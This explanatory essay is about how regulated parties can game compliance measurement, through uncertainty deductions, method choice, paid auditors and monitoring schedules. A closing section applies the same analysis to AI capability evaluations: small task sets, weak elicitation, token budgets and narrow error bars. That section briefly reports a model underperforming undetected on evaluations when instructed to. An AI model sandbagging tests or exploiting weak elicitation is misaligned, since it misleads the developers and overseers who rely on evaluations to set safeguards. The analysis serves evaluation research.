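Keeping four samples but using a method twice as noisy would help the plant as much as cutting the samples to one. Choosing an insensitive method helps the plant the most by far, under either decision rule.

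Laboratories get different results even when they use the same method. If their systematic differences have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the lowest of four laboratories will read about 5 percent below the average. An operator can keep hiring that laboratory without knowing why its results are low.

Operators have the most control over wastewater tests. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, they do much of this testing in their own laboratories because they need the same measurements to run the treatment plant. Outside firms do most of the air testing, which requires expensive sampling equipment.

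Letting the operator choose the method also increases the deduction, because the uncertainty then has to cover the differences between methods, as Speziale and Robinson noted in Envirotech Online. Suppose each method has a U of 10 and the differences between methods have a standard deviation of 5. With k = 2, the differences contribute 2 × 5 = 10, so U rises to √(10² + 10²), or about 14. An operator who picks a method that reads 5 too low can then expect to pass at a true level of up to 119, compared with 110 if the permit had named a single unbiased method.

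### The European order of precedence

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive narrows the choice by ranking measurement standards. Combustion plants, waste incinerators and titanium dioxide producers must use European (EN) standards from CEN where they exist. Otherwise they may use ISO, national or other international standards that provide data "of an equivalent scientific quality". Many of the EU's conclusions on best available techniques repeat this order for other industries.

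EN standards come first partly because of how CEN develops them. Brinkmann and colleagues explain that laboratories from several countries must test a method, both in the laboratory and at plants in different parts of Europe. CEN's member countries then have to adopt the standard unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ISO does not always follow the same process, and a national standard may reflect only one country's experience. The phrase "equivalent scientific quality" has no numerical threshold, so an operator has more room to argue where no EN standard exists.

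The ranking also determines which method is treated as right when two methods disagree. CEN defines a reference method as one that gives the accepted value "by convention", and a standard reference method as one that European or national law prescribes. The convention gives the limit value a definite meaning, but the reference result then counts as true even if the method is biased.

### When the prescribed method is out of date

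Prescribed methods can fall behind technology. Lewandowski and Woodfield (2014), in *Measurement uncertainty*, complained that European regulators still relied on manual reference methods that were no longer the best available techniques. They doubted that these methods were the best basis for checking the quality of automatic monitors.

The same thing happened to the EU's rules for meters and other measuring instruments. The *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2014/32/EU* (2026) acknowledges that the technical requirements had not changed for more than 20 years. They did not cover electric car chargers, and they dealt inadequately with hydrogen and direct current.

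A prescribed method can also preserve a known bias. If a reference method reads 10 percent low, a new method that reads correctly appears to read 11 percent high. No operator near the limit would want to adopt the new method, because it would turn a passing result of 95 into a failing 106.

A biased method does less harm if every plant uses it. When lawmakers base a limit on data from that method, most of the bias cancels out, and switching to an accurate method would make the limit stricter without changing the number. Regulators who replace a reference method should therefore review the limit at the same time. Letting each operator decide when to switch would be worse, since only those who gained from the new method would adopt it.

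### Proving that another method is equivalent

A compromise is to let operators and laboratories use another method once someone has shown that it agrees with the reference method. For air emissions, CEN's standard EN 14793 sets out how to do this in three steps:

1. The laboratory describes the alternative method and the conditions it is meant for, including the range of concentrations and the other substances in the gas.
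2. It determines the method's performance, calculates its expanded uncertainty where appropriate, and checks that this is within the maximum allowed for the reference method.
3. It uses both methods on the same gas, at a plant or on a recognized test bench, to check the alternative's repeatability and look for systematic differences.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when a laboratory measures the same thing more than once. In each trial, the laboratory takes parallel measurements with each method. Take three trials with invented readings (a real study would need more):

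| Trial | Alternative method, two readings | Average | Reference method, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 and 52 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 99 and 103 | 101 | 112 |
| 3 | 147 and 153 | 150 | 167 |

To find the alternative's repeatability standard deviation, the laboratory squares each reading's distance from its trial average and adds up the squares, which gives 34. It then divides this by the number of readings minus the number of trials, 6 − 3, and takes the square root, which gives about 3.4.

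The laboratory checks for bias by fitting a line through the two methods' averages. The slope is the standard deviation of the alternative's averages divided by that of the reference averages, here 50/56, or 0.89. The intercept is 100.3 − 0.89 × 111.3, or about 1. A perfect match would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. This alternative reads roughly 10 percent lower than the reference method, although its readings agree well with each other.

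The repeatability check is needed because noise can hide bias. If the only test were for a statistically significant difference between the methods, a sloppy comparison would pass most easily, as it did for generic drugs under the old rules. The standard therefore caps the repeatability standard deviation at a value tied to the reference method, which an applicant cannot raise by doing careless work.

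Proof of equivalence is also a limited safeguard. It shows that a method agrees with the reference method only under the conditions of the study, not that either method is accurate. A method that works in the dry gas from a gas turbine may fail in the wet, dirty gas from an incinerator. The study cannot rule out small differences, so an operator with several equivalent methods can still pick the one that reads lowest. An authority could prevent this by requiring operators to choose a method before the test and keep it for several years. The choice of laboratory needs separate rules because equivalence does not show how well a particular team uses a method.

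The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews alternative methods itself. Developers of new methods for testing waste water can apply for the agency's approval (EPA, 2021). The agency adds approved methods to its official list, and according to EPA (2024) they are cheaper, faster or greener than the existing methods for the same pollutant. Central review takes the agency time, but a plant with an interest in the outcome does not have to organize the comparison of methods.

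### Approved methods that miss the pollutant

A list of approved methods still leaves a choice, which can determine whether a pollutant is detected. Under American wastewater rules, EPA had approved several methods for many pollutants, some far more sensitive than others. EPA wrote in *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES)* (2014) that it had never expected applicants to choose an insensitive method, "thereby masking the presence of a pollutant", when a better one was available.

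The main example was mercury, for which EPA published two methods, in 2002 and 2007, that were several orders of magnitude more sensitive than the older ones. Several states had set water quality criteria for mercury below what the older methods could detect. With an older method, a plant could discharge mercury above the criterion and truthfully report that it had found none.

A plant gains most from missing a pollutant when it applies for its permit, because the authority uses the application's test results to decide whether the permit needs a limit for that pollutant. A test too insensitive to detect the pollutant can leave the plant with no limit on it.

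The 2014 rule requires applicants to use a "sufficiently sensitive" approved method, and requires authorities to prescribe one in the permit. It relies on the minimum level, EPA's term for the limit of quantification. A method qualifies if it meets any of these criteria:

- Its minimum level is at or below the water quality criterion or permit limit.
- For permit applications only, its minimum level is above the criterion, but the discharge contains enough of the pollutant for the method to measure it.
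- It has the lowest minimum level of all the approved methods.

Suppose the criterion is 10 and the approved methods have minimum levels of 200, 20 and 0.5. The applicant may always use the third method. It may use the second if the discharge contains 50, because the method can measure that amount, but not if the discharge contains 15. It may use the first only if the discharge contains at least 200. If the applicant submits results from a method that does not qualify, the authority can treat the application as incomplete and refuse to process it until the applicant tests again.

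EU water law is stricter on this point. When the standard is 10, it normally requires a limit of quantification of 3, while the American rule accepts 10. A limit of 10 is enough to detect an exceedance in a single sample, but it is less suitable for averages, because the method could not quantify many of the results from a river or discharge that alternates between 9 and 12.

The rule has exceptions. If EPA has not approved a method for a pollutant, the applicant may use any suitable method but must describe it. If other substances in the wastewater interfere with the test, the authority may accept a higher minimum level or another approved method. The applicant must first show that it made a reasonable effort to solve the problem, for example by cleaning up the sample with published procedures. EPA expects such cases to be rare and reports that experienced laboratories often do better than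 the published minimum levels.

The last exception concerns limits of "zero discharge" or "no detect". A more sensitive method might find traces of a pollutant that a plant's treatment technology could never remove completely. In that case, the authority may keep using the method on which the limit was based. This avoids tightening the limit by accident, but it also means that a plant can meet a "zero" limit while discharging amounts too small for the old method to detect.

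EPA received 25 letters on its proposal, mostly from public sewage works and industry groups. Some commenters argued that accuracy, precision and selectivity (the ability to tell one substance from another) mattered as well as sensitivity. EPA replied that it already considers these when it approves a method. That is a fair answer to the worry that the rule would favor sensitive but otherwise poor methods, but approval only sets a minimum standard. A plant near its limit can still choose the noisier of two sufficiently sensitive methods, or the one that tends to read low.

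### Using up the permitted error

EU law sets a maximum permissible error for each type of measuring instrument, and the instrument may not exploit this error "or systematically favour any party". Without that clause, a manufacturer or seller could profit by biasing instruments in its own favor within the permitted error.

The 2026 amendment applies the clause to chargers for electric vehicles, dispensers of compressed gases such as hydrogen, and devices that convert gas readings or determine the energy content of gas. The permitted errors at normal operating conditions include:

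| Instrument | Maximum permissible error |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicle charger, class A, B or C | 2%, 1% or 0.5% |
| Compressed hydrogen dispenser | 2% |
| Dispenser for other compressed gases | 1.5% |
| Device that determines the energy content of gas | 0.5% or 1%, depending on the class |

For chargers, the percentages apply at medium and high currents. At very low currents, a class A charger may be wrong by 25 percent.

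Suppose a company sets all its class A chargers to read 1.9 percent high, which is within the permitted 2 percent. If the company delivers 100 million kilowatt-hours a year at €0.50 each, its customers pay €950,000 for electricity they never received. The clause forbids this because the errors all favor the seller.

One charger that reads 1.9 percent high proves little, since an honest manufacturer will produce some that read high and some that read low. Twenty chargers that all read high are much better evidence, because the chance of that is about one in a million if high and low errors are equally likely. Inspectors therefore need to record the size and direction of each instrument's error, as well as whether the instrument passed. The clause sets no numerical limit on the average error, so there is room for dispute when the pattern is weaker.

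Emissions law could adopt the same rule against systematically favoring one party. A plant can meet a cap on uncertainty and still choose the lowest-reading method every time. The rule would also cover a coal plant whose scale always reads 1 percent low. It would be harder to enforce than with chargers, because an inspector can test a charger against a known amount of electricity, but nobody knows exactly how much dust is in a stack.

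### Evidence from outside the reference test

A mandatory test causes the most serious problem when no other evidence counts. In *United States v. Kaiser Steel Corp.*, a federal court in California held that EPA could prove a violation of a particular air rule only with the reference test. The ruling severely limited the agency's enforcement powers, according to *The Clean Air Act's Credible Evidence Rule*, an article in the Vermont Law Review.

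Reference tests were too rare to be relied on that heavily. EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) cites a 1990 government report that found major plants typically had one every five years. A test could take a week or more and cost up to $100,000. A one-week test every five years covers about 0.4 percent of the time, and the plants usually scheduled and ran the tests themselves. They could "fine tune" their equipment beforehand, so even an accurate method could give results that were not typical of everyday operation.

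Congress overruled the Kaiser Steel decision in 1990, and a 1997 EPA rule removed the remaining doubt about the agency's own regulations. Regulators and citizens can now use any credible evidence to prove a violation, and a plant can use it in its defense. EPA's *Clean Air Act Credible Evidence Rule Finalized* (1997) lists continuous monitoring data, equipment operating records, engineering analyses and witness testimony as credible evidence.

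The reference method remains the benchmark, because other evidence counts only if it bears on what the reference test would have found. EPA gives the example of smoke, for which the reference method requires a trained observer to judge a plume's opacity while the sun is at a certain angle. An electronic monitor in the stack has its own light source, and EPA uses such monitors to certify the observers. If the monitor records a violation, nobody has to prove that the sun was shining. If the observer's method were still the only accepted proof, a plant could release black smoke every night without risk.

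The 1997 rule complements the 2014 rule, which restricts the methods a discharger may use. Under the 1997 rule, an air polluter's choice of method no longer decides what evidence exists against it. Industry groups objected that plants would not know what evidence to expect, and that continuous data would reveal many minor violations and invite lawsuits. EPA replied that courts routinely judge evidence of all kinds and that it concentrates its own lawsuits on serious cases. Howard, Guerrero and Ohta argue in *Test Methods Matter* that the official test methods can survive the rule, and find that courts have recognized the rule but limited its reach.

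A recent dispute in Louisiana shows how a mandatory method can protect polluters by excluding other people's measurements. A state law requires community air monitoring programs that allege violations to use the latest EPA-approved methods, according to the Louisiana Legislature. A particle monitor that meets the law's requirements costs $58,691, about 200 times as much as the roughly $289 monitor that community groups often use, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Louisiana hit with federal lawsuit for de facto ban*.

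EPA regional administrator Nance (2024) warned a state senator that a bill of this kind would conflict with the credible evidence rule if it excluded data that regulators considered credible. The Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring* says the bill's supporters gave no examples of inaccurate or misleading community data. The president of the Louisiana Chemical Association, quoted by Legal Newsline, replied that data used for penalties or lawsuits should meet the same standards as industry's own data, and that residents can still publish their findings.

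His argument is somewhat persuasive for penalties. A cheap sensor on someone's porch measures the air there, not the concentration in a stack, so it would rarely prove a breach of an emission limit by itself. But it could still serve as a screening test that gives the authority a reason to send a better instrument. The Louisiana law discourages even screening. George Wyeth, a former EPA lawyer quoted in Michigan Public's *Community groups say Louisiana is trying to stop them from monitoring air* (2025), found the law's requirements so unclear that a resident might "just stay away from it". Kentucky has since passed a similar law.

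## Do regulated parties act on the incentive?

None of the sources cited here documents an operator choosing a noisier method, or a laboratory overstating its uncertainty, to gain a larger deduction. Speziale and Robinson warned that operators might come to prefer poor laboratories but gave no examples. In its letter on a common EU method, the European Commission gives differing national approaches as the reason for reform and doesn't mention abuse.

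Enforcement files may contain cases, but probably few. An operator who picks the noisier of two permitted methods breaks no rule, and a laboratory can defend a high U as caution. Where authorities subtract a fixed maximum, the stated U does not affect the verdict. Many plants also don't need a deduction. One sulfur dioxide monitor in Speziale's presentation was reading a few mg/m³ against a limit of 50, so that plant would pass under any decision rule. The waste industry expects this margin to shrink as permits adopt lower limits, so operators' past behavior may not predict their future behavior well.

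Carbon project developers often pick the values that earn them the most credits, but those choices bias the estimate rather than increase its uncertainty.

### Understatement may be more common than inflation

Some evidence suggests that laboratories understate uncertainty. Brinkmann and colleagues describe comparisons between laboratories, including those on the INERIS test loop, that generally give a higher uncertainty than calculation does. These comparisons take the spread between the teams' results as the uncertainty, so they include sampling and human errors that calculations leave out. According to Speziale, calculations also omit the uncertainty from data handling and, for a continuous monitor, from the reference method used to calibrate it.

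These omissions can be large. If a laboratory calculated an uncertainty of 20 percent, the limit in the dust standard, but the true uncertainty was the 60 percent that INERIS found at the incinerator limit, the missed sources would have a combined uncertainty of √(60² − 20²), or about 57 percent.

One such source affects measurements of hydrogen chloride. In gas without ammonia, the teams' uncertainty was about 45 percent at 20 mg/m³. Many plants inject ammonia to reduce nitrogen oxides, and it combines with hydrogen chloride to form ammonium chloride, which disturbs the measurement of both. With ammonia in the gas, the uncertainty was 50 to 180 percent at concentrations of 5 to 20 mg/m³, and a calculation based on clean test gas would miss ammonia's effect.

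Most of the INERIS figures compare the spread with what the standards allow, not with the uncertainties that laboratories report. For mercury, a rough comparison with laboratories' own figures is possible. England's Environment Agency based its 30 percent maximum on the uncertainties that laboratories were using, whereas the INERIS study gives 50 percent at 50 µg/m³.

Waste industry associations paid for the INERIS study, *Study of the performances of existing and under development AMSs* (Raventos and Poulleau, 2017), but Raventos and Poulleau lead French standards committees, and European experts reviewed their work. A more serious problem is that a few poor teams can widen the spread of results, so a careful laboratory's small U may be correct even when the group's uncertainty is large. The comparisons also cover a narrower range of conditions, such as supply voltage, than the calculation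 does.

Laboratories have good reason to keep U low. They must show, normally by calculation, that U is within the maximum set by the standard. A dust laboratory that stated a U of 60 percent would be reporting that its measurement failed the standard, and in England its client would still get a deduction of only 20 percent. Clients who want a reliable number may also prefer a laboratory with a smaller U.

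Under the deduction rule, understatement hurts the operator. Take a dust limit of 10 mg/m³, a real uncertainty of 6 and normally distributed, unbiased errors:

| True level (mg/m³) | Passes if the laboratory states U = 2 | Passes if it states U = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 84% | 99% |
| 12 | 50% | 90% |

If laboratories do understate U this much, the deduction rule is less lenient in practice than on paper.

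Nitrogen oxides are an exception. The standard allows an uncertainty of 10 percent, and INERIS found only 6 percent at the incinerator limit. A laboratory that stated the full 10 percent would raise the highest passing reading from about 106 to 111 percent of the limit while staying within the allowed uncertainty. Sulfur dioxide leaves slightly more room to overstate uncertainty. The standard allows 20 percent and INERIS found 16, so stating the full 20 percent would raise the highest passing reading from about 119 to 125 percent of the limit. These two pollutants are therefore the best places to look for inflated uncertainty.

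The wide spread also increases the benefit of hiring the laboratory that tends to report the lowest results. If half of the variance in the dust results came from lasting differences between teams, then at the incinerator limit the lowest of four teams would read about 2.2 mg/m³ below the average. That is slightly more than the 2 mg/m³ deduction that the standard's maximum allows.

### When plants stopped choosing their auditors

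There is much better evidence that paying for a test can distort the result. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their readings to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly $800, and plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

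Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
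- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made repeat visits to plants under the old system. For dust from boiler stacks, where the limit was 150 mg/m³, auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the limit, but 59 percent were over it in the repeat readings. Auditors reported levels between 75 and 100 percent of the limit at 73 percent of plants, compared with 19 percent in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

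Random error cannot explain this pattern, because it would have scattered the auditors' readings on both sides of the limit. The plants were not aiming for a level just below the limit either, because the repeat readings would then have clustered there too.

The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported higher pollution at the plants where they had nothing to gain from a favorable result, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. But auditors in the treatment group still put 39 percent of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

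The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

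Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers had not randomized its timing.

The auditors in Gujarat changed the readings, not their uncertainty. Their false readings were less scattered than the real ones. An auditor who can safely invent a reading of 140 against a limit of 150 gains nothing from a larger U. Inflating U would be more tempting where outside checks make inventing readings risky, as they do for accredited European laboratories. The experiment makes it more plausible that a laboratory would inflate its uncertainty for a client, but it cannot show how often this happens.

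### Cleaner air on monitored days

In the United States, many stations that measure airborne particles run only one day in six to save money, on dates that EPA publishes in advance. A county that breaks the air quality standards faces tighter rules for its factories and may lose federal highway funding.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 stations that sampled one day in six. Pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7 percent when a county's average for the previous month had exceeded 15 µg/m³, the level of the annual standard, and close to zero after a month of clean air.

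The monitored days rotate through the week and the seasons, so coincidence is unlikely, and several checks support this. There was no gap at stations that measured every day, or at more than 800 stations that mostly used the same schedule but measured pollutants with no legal standard. When 490 of the one-in-six-day stations closed, the gap around them disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that people had been holding back emissions on those days rather than moving them to other days.

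Local governments may have contributed to the gap. On monitored days, they were 10 percent more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. But the schedule affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so they can account for only a small part of the gap. The study does not establish who else cut emissions. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can shift production more easily than power stations.

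The effect on a county's record is modest on average. If pollution at ground level follows the satellite figures, a station that records 14.8 µg/m³ would have recorded 15.0 had it run every day. With a 7 percent gap, a recorded 14.2 would correspond to a true average of 15.0, a large enough difference to matter for a county near the standard.

Like the incentive under the deduction rule, this response is strongest where a small change could alter the verdict. But the stations may have measured accurately. The air itself changed on the days they ran, and no one gained an allowance for uncertainty.

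The choice of monitoring schedule is a closer parallel. Some states got exemptions from more frequent monitoring by citing its cost, and less frequent monitoring gives a less certain average. But cost is a believable reason, since a station that sampled every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year and a daily one about $41,000, so the exemptions do not show that states wanted weaker evidence.

Other work finds signs that some local governments avoided taking measurements. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to be out of service when the government had issued a pollution alert based on its own forecasts. They examined more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters that fitted this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Missing readings on dirty days bias the average downward, whereas a noisy instrument would make it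 less certain. Still, this is closer to measuring badly on purpose than anything in Gujarat, because the party responsible for the air also ran the monitor.

### How to test for inflated uncertainty

Stated uncertainties that cluster at the legal maximum would be suspicious but would not prove inflation. If the maximum is 20 percent, a laboratory with a real U of 12 percent might report 20 to help a client, but one with a real U of 40 percent might also report 20 to satisfy the standard. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know how the stated figures changed with the client's incentive.

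Article 15a of the revised Industrial Emissions Directive could provide the necessary change. The European Commission's 2024 proposal would base the deduction on each monitor's QAL2 result. If the final method does the same, operators near the limit in countries that now deduct a fixed maximum will gain from more scatter in that test for the first time.

Researchers could collect QAL2 results from before and after the switch and compare plants close to their limits with plants far below them. If operators act on the incentive, the scatter should rise at the plants close to their limits but not at the others. A change in equipment or laboratory practice that affected all plants would shift the scatter in both groups. Plants in countries that already deduct the achieved uncertainty could serve as a second comparison group. Researchers would also have to allow for changes in emissions, because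 relative uncertainty rises as concentrations fall.

Such a study would need at least 120 or so plants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent rise in scatter, because a standard deviation from 15 pairs of readings has a standard error of about 19 percent. It would need more if scatter also changed for other reasons. Finding that many should be possible, since Poland alone expected its draft rules to cover 820 installations. Industry has known about the proposal since late 2024, so the earlier results should ideally date from before then.

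A rise in the standard deviation at plants near their limits would not be enough to identify its cause. Authorities could follow Gujarat's example and send a second laboratory, chosen at random, to repeat some of the tests. If the operator's laboratory found a standard deviation of 17 and the second found 11, the difference would suggest a problem with the first laboratory's work. If both found 17, the monitor itself was noisy, and the operator might have chosen a noisy monitor or neglected its maintenance.

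Periodic tests allow a simpler check, which could start now in England because the deduction there already depends on the laboratory's stated U. A laboratory that uses the same method at the same concentration should state about the same U for every client. If it consistently stated a higher U for clients whose readings were just over the limit, that would be direct evidence of inflation. Nitrogen oxides would be a good first choice because their permitted maximum U leaves room to inflate.

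## Can small test sets and weak elicitation keep an AI model below a threshold?

AI developers control their own tests more fully than plant operators do. Several have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they must apply stronger safeguards, and they check new models against these thresholds before release. The developer usually decides which tasks to use, how many to include, how hard to try to get good performance from the model, and how to interpret the scores. In many cases it also set the threshold, whereas an authority sets a plant's limit.

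Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows how this works for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing new weapons. Nobody can test either ability directly, so Anthropic gives the model related tasks, compares some of its scores with those of human experts, and asks specialists how useful they found the model.

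The thresholds are written in words, so someone has to decide what a score of, say, 0.8 on a virology task implies about weapons. A stack test doesn't require this step because the limit and the reading are both in milligrams. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' methods differ partly because they have different resources and partly because they expect different abilities from their models.

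### What 20 tasks can show

To see the effect of a small test, suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate on some class of hacking tasks and the model's true rate is 60 percent. The developer counts the model as over the threshold only if a one-sided test at the 5 percent level shows that its rate is above 50 percent. This is a deduction rule in which the number of tasks takes the place of the instrument's precision.

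With 20 independent tasks, a model exactly at the threshold has a 5.8 percent chance of solving at least 14, which is slightly too high, and a 2.1 percent chance of solving at least 15. The developer therefore needs at least 15 successes. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent has only about a 13 percent chance of getting that many.

| Independent tasks | Successes needed | Detected if the true rate is 60% | Detected if it is 70% | Detected if it is 80% |
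|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 50 | 32 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 113 | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small test helps the developer mostly because a crossing has to be proven. If the developer instead counted any score above 50 percent as a crossing, a 20-task test would catch the model whose true success rate is 60 percent about 76 percent of the time.

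Developers seldom announce a formal test like this one, so the table describes what their evidence could support, not how they decide. But a developer that treats a model as safe because its tests have not shown danger is informally applying the same rule.

Running each task several times helps less than it seems to. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, separates two sources of noise. Some tasks are harder than others, and a model may solve the same task on one run and fail it on the next. With n tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

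(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. If the tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so even an endless number of runs removes only two-thirds of the variance. Under these assumptions, 20 tasks with ten runs each produce 200 results but carry as much information as single runs of 50 tasks. The developer would detect the model at 60 percent well under half the time, instead of 86 percent of the time. (If the threshold concerned only those 20 tasks, repeated runs would be enough. A developer presumably wants to know about hacking in general.)

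Related tasks also reduce the effective sample size. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, and accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. Because effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, 200 tasks as closely related as these would provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. On a test that translates each math problem into several languages, the standard error grew by a factor of 1.88, which would make 200 tasks equivalent to about 57. On a third test, the factor was only 1.10. Ten attacks on one simulated company network might overlap as much as the DROP questions, but readers can't tell unless the developer publishes results for each task.

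The usual formula for error bars is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated results with a known true success rate. With 100 questions, the intervals should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time but did so 92.5 percent of the time.

The formula works worst when a model fails every task. For a success rate p, it gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is zero, so a model that fails 20 out of 20 tasks appears certain never to succeed. The two methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one, both put the upper end at about 16 percent. A success rate that high could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. An error bar that is too narrow helps a developer who offers a low score as proof of safety, much as an understated U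 helps a plant under the addition rule.

### Elicitation changes the score itself

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some methods: writing better prompts, giving the model tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, and using software that guides the model through a long task. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

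Weak elicitation acts like a laboratory that reads low. If it pulls the model's success rate down from 60 to 45 percent, the results look like this:

| Tasks | Crossing detected, full elicitation | Crossing detected, weak elicitation | 95% interval around a score of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 0.6% | 26% to 66% |
| 200 | 86% | under 0.1% | 38% to 52% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 43% to 47% |

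Adding tasks makes the wrong answer more convincing. The interval from 20 tasks is wide enough to include the true rate of 60 percent, but the interval from 2,000 tasks is narrow and lies entirely below the threshold. Further testing with the same setup would not reveal the error.

The most systematic measurements of the effect come from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, most of whom work at AISI. They gave six models far more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. The average gains from the extra tokens were:

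| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

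A small token budget can greatly understate what a model can do or barely affect its score, and it is hard to guess which without testing a larger budget. The usual budgets for software tasks were already large. The HealthBench budget was tiny, but raising it made no real difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. In a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

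Letting models submit more than one answer added 6 to 17 points, depending on the test. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. This is realistic for a hacker, who finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but less so for someone designing a pathogen, who might need weeks in a laboratory to learn the same thing. How much elicitation is enough therefore depends on the threat.

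In hacking tests, the token budget a model is given could by itself determine whether the model crosses a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security company Irregular, reports that success rates rise by about the same amount each time the budget doubles. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. If the threshold were 20 percent, a tester could put that model above or below it by choosing the budget.

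A low budget is not suspicious in itself. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understates what they can do. The same article shows why the version tested matters. A later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. (By the Wilson method, 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11 to 60 percent.)

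A model may also recognize a test and deliberately underperform. OpenAI found in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to.

### What developers publish

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published by AI Lab Watch in June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman criticized the test reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies reported high scores and then concluded that the model was safe without explaining why. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3, which did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below the threshold and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice biology tests but gave no human scores for comparison.

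His other complaint was weak elicitation, for which he gave three examples:

- On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had got 0.51 from the same model.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and performance on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent.
- DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts instead of one.

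Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because too little is public for a systematic study. They show how big the error can be but not its typical size. Anthropic had noted that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but it did not explain the gap. Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, so the conclusion was right even though the tests did not support it.

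DeepMind's change is partly a change in what counts as success. A model that succeeds in 15 percent of attempts has a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Counting several attempts is right if a user can retry easily and can recognize a good result, which is often true of programming.

Anthropic's card of September 2026 answers part of the criticism. For each automated biology test, Anthropic states the score it would consider notable:

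| Test | Size and effort | Notable if | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | 2 tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
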